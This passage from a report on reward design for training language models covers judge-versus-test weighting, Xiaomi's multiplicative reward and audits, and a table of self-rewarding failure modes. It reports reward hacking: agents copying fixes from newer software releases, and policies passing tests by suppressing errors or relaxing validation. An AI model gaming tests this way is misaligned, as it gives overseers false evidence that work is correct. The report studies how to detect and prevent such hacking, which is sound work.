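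Giving the program's check such a small share of the reward may not be enough on its own. Both signals have a maximum of 25 points. If the team simply adds them with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, raising the judge's average rating by one point out of five gains 4.5 points, while failing the program's check loses 2.5. A trick that fooled the judge could then raise the policy's total reward even if it made the prediction wrong. The other two measures may therefore provide much of the protection.

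Xiaomi avoids this trade-off for some of the coding tasks in *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) by multiplying the signals:

$$R = R_{\text{test}} \cdot S_{\text{solution}} \cdot S_{\text{behaviour}}$$

A program that fails its tests gets zero however highly the grader rates it, so the grader's scores only distinguish between programs that pass. For office tasks, the grader is an earlier version of MiMo, and separate programs check facts such as the values in a database.

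Xiaomi found that tests need protection too. Some agents fixed a bug by installing a newer release of the same software and copying the solution. Before training, Xiaomi had a dedicated agent search for such shortcuts, and closed the ones it found until it found no more. Xiaomi continued the audits during training because the policy could discover new shortcuts, and a grader set the reward to zero in confirmed cases. Confirmed cases stayed below 2% of attempts, though that figure excludes any hacking the grader missed.

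In a comparison on coding tasks, policies trained without the online grader increasingly passed tests by suppressing errors or relaxing validation. Policies trained with it tended to make smaller, more precise changes. A model's judgement and a check such as a test suite can therefore each correct weaknesses in the other.

### The weakest anchor for each failure

The table lists the least outside information that has prevented or reduced each failure, or that should do so in theory. "Argument only" marks the cases without a direct experiment.

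| Failure | Least outside information | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Growing preference for long answers | Knowing that length isn't quality, and penalising it | One round of DICE; answers probably grew longer later |
| A bias that nobody has named | Outside judgements of answers chosen to reveal it | Argument only |
| Falling quality after several rounds | A few hundred outside comparisons per round, to decide when to stop | Argument only; DICE's scores show the benefit in hindsight |
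| Reward hacking on checkable tasks | Verified rewards on under 1% of problems, with half the training weight | Shen and colleagues, with very small models and separate judges; some hacking persisted |
| Reward hacking on open-ended tasks | Fresh outside labels and a retrained judge every round | Wolf and colleagues; reduced but not prevented |
| Self-written problems without stable answers | A program that rejects them | Pu and colleagues, on one Python task |
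| The same answer to every problem | Correct answers to the training problems | Argument only, from Ding's mathematical model |
| Chosen and rejected answers becoming alike | None; the initial model can supply rejected answers | Two rounds of Temporal Self-Rewarding |
| DPO moving probability to unintended answers | None; removing pairs of similar answers is enough | Razin and colleagues' experiments on refusals |
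| The implicit reward then favouring those answers | A competent outside judge in the next round | Argument only |
| Loss of rare answers when imitating generated text | A random 10% of the original data | Shumailov and colleagues, with one small model; doesn't carry over directly to DPO |
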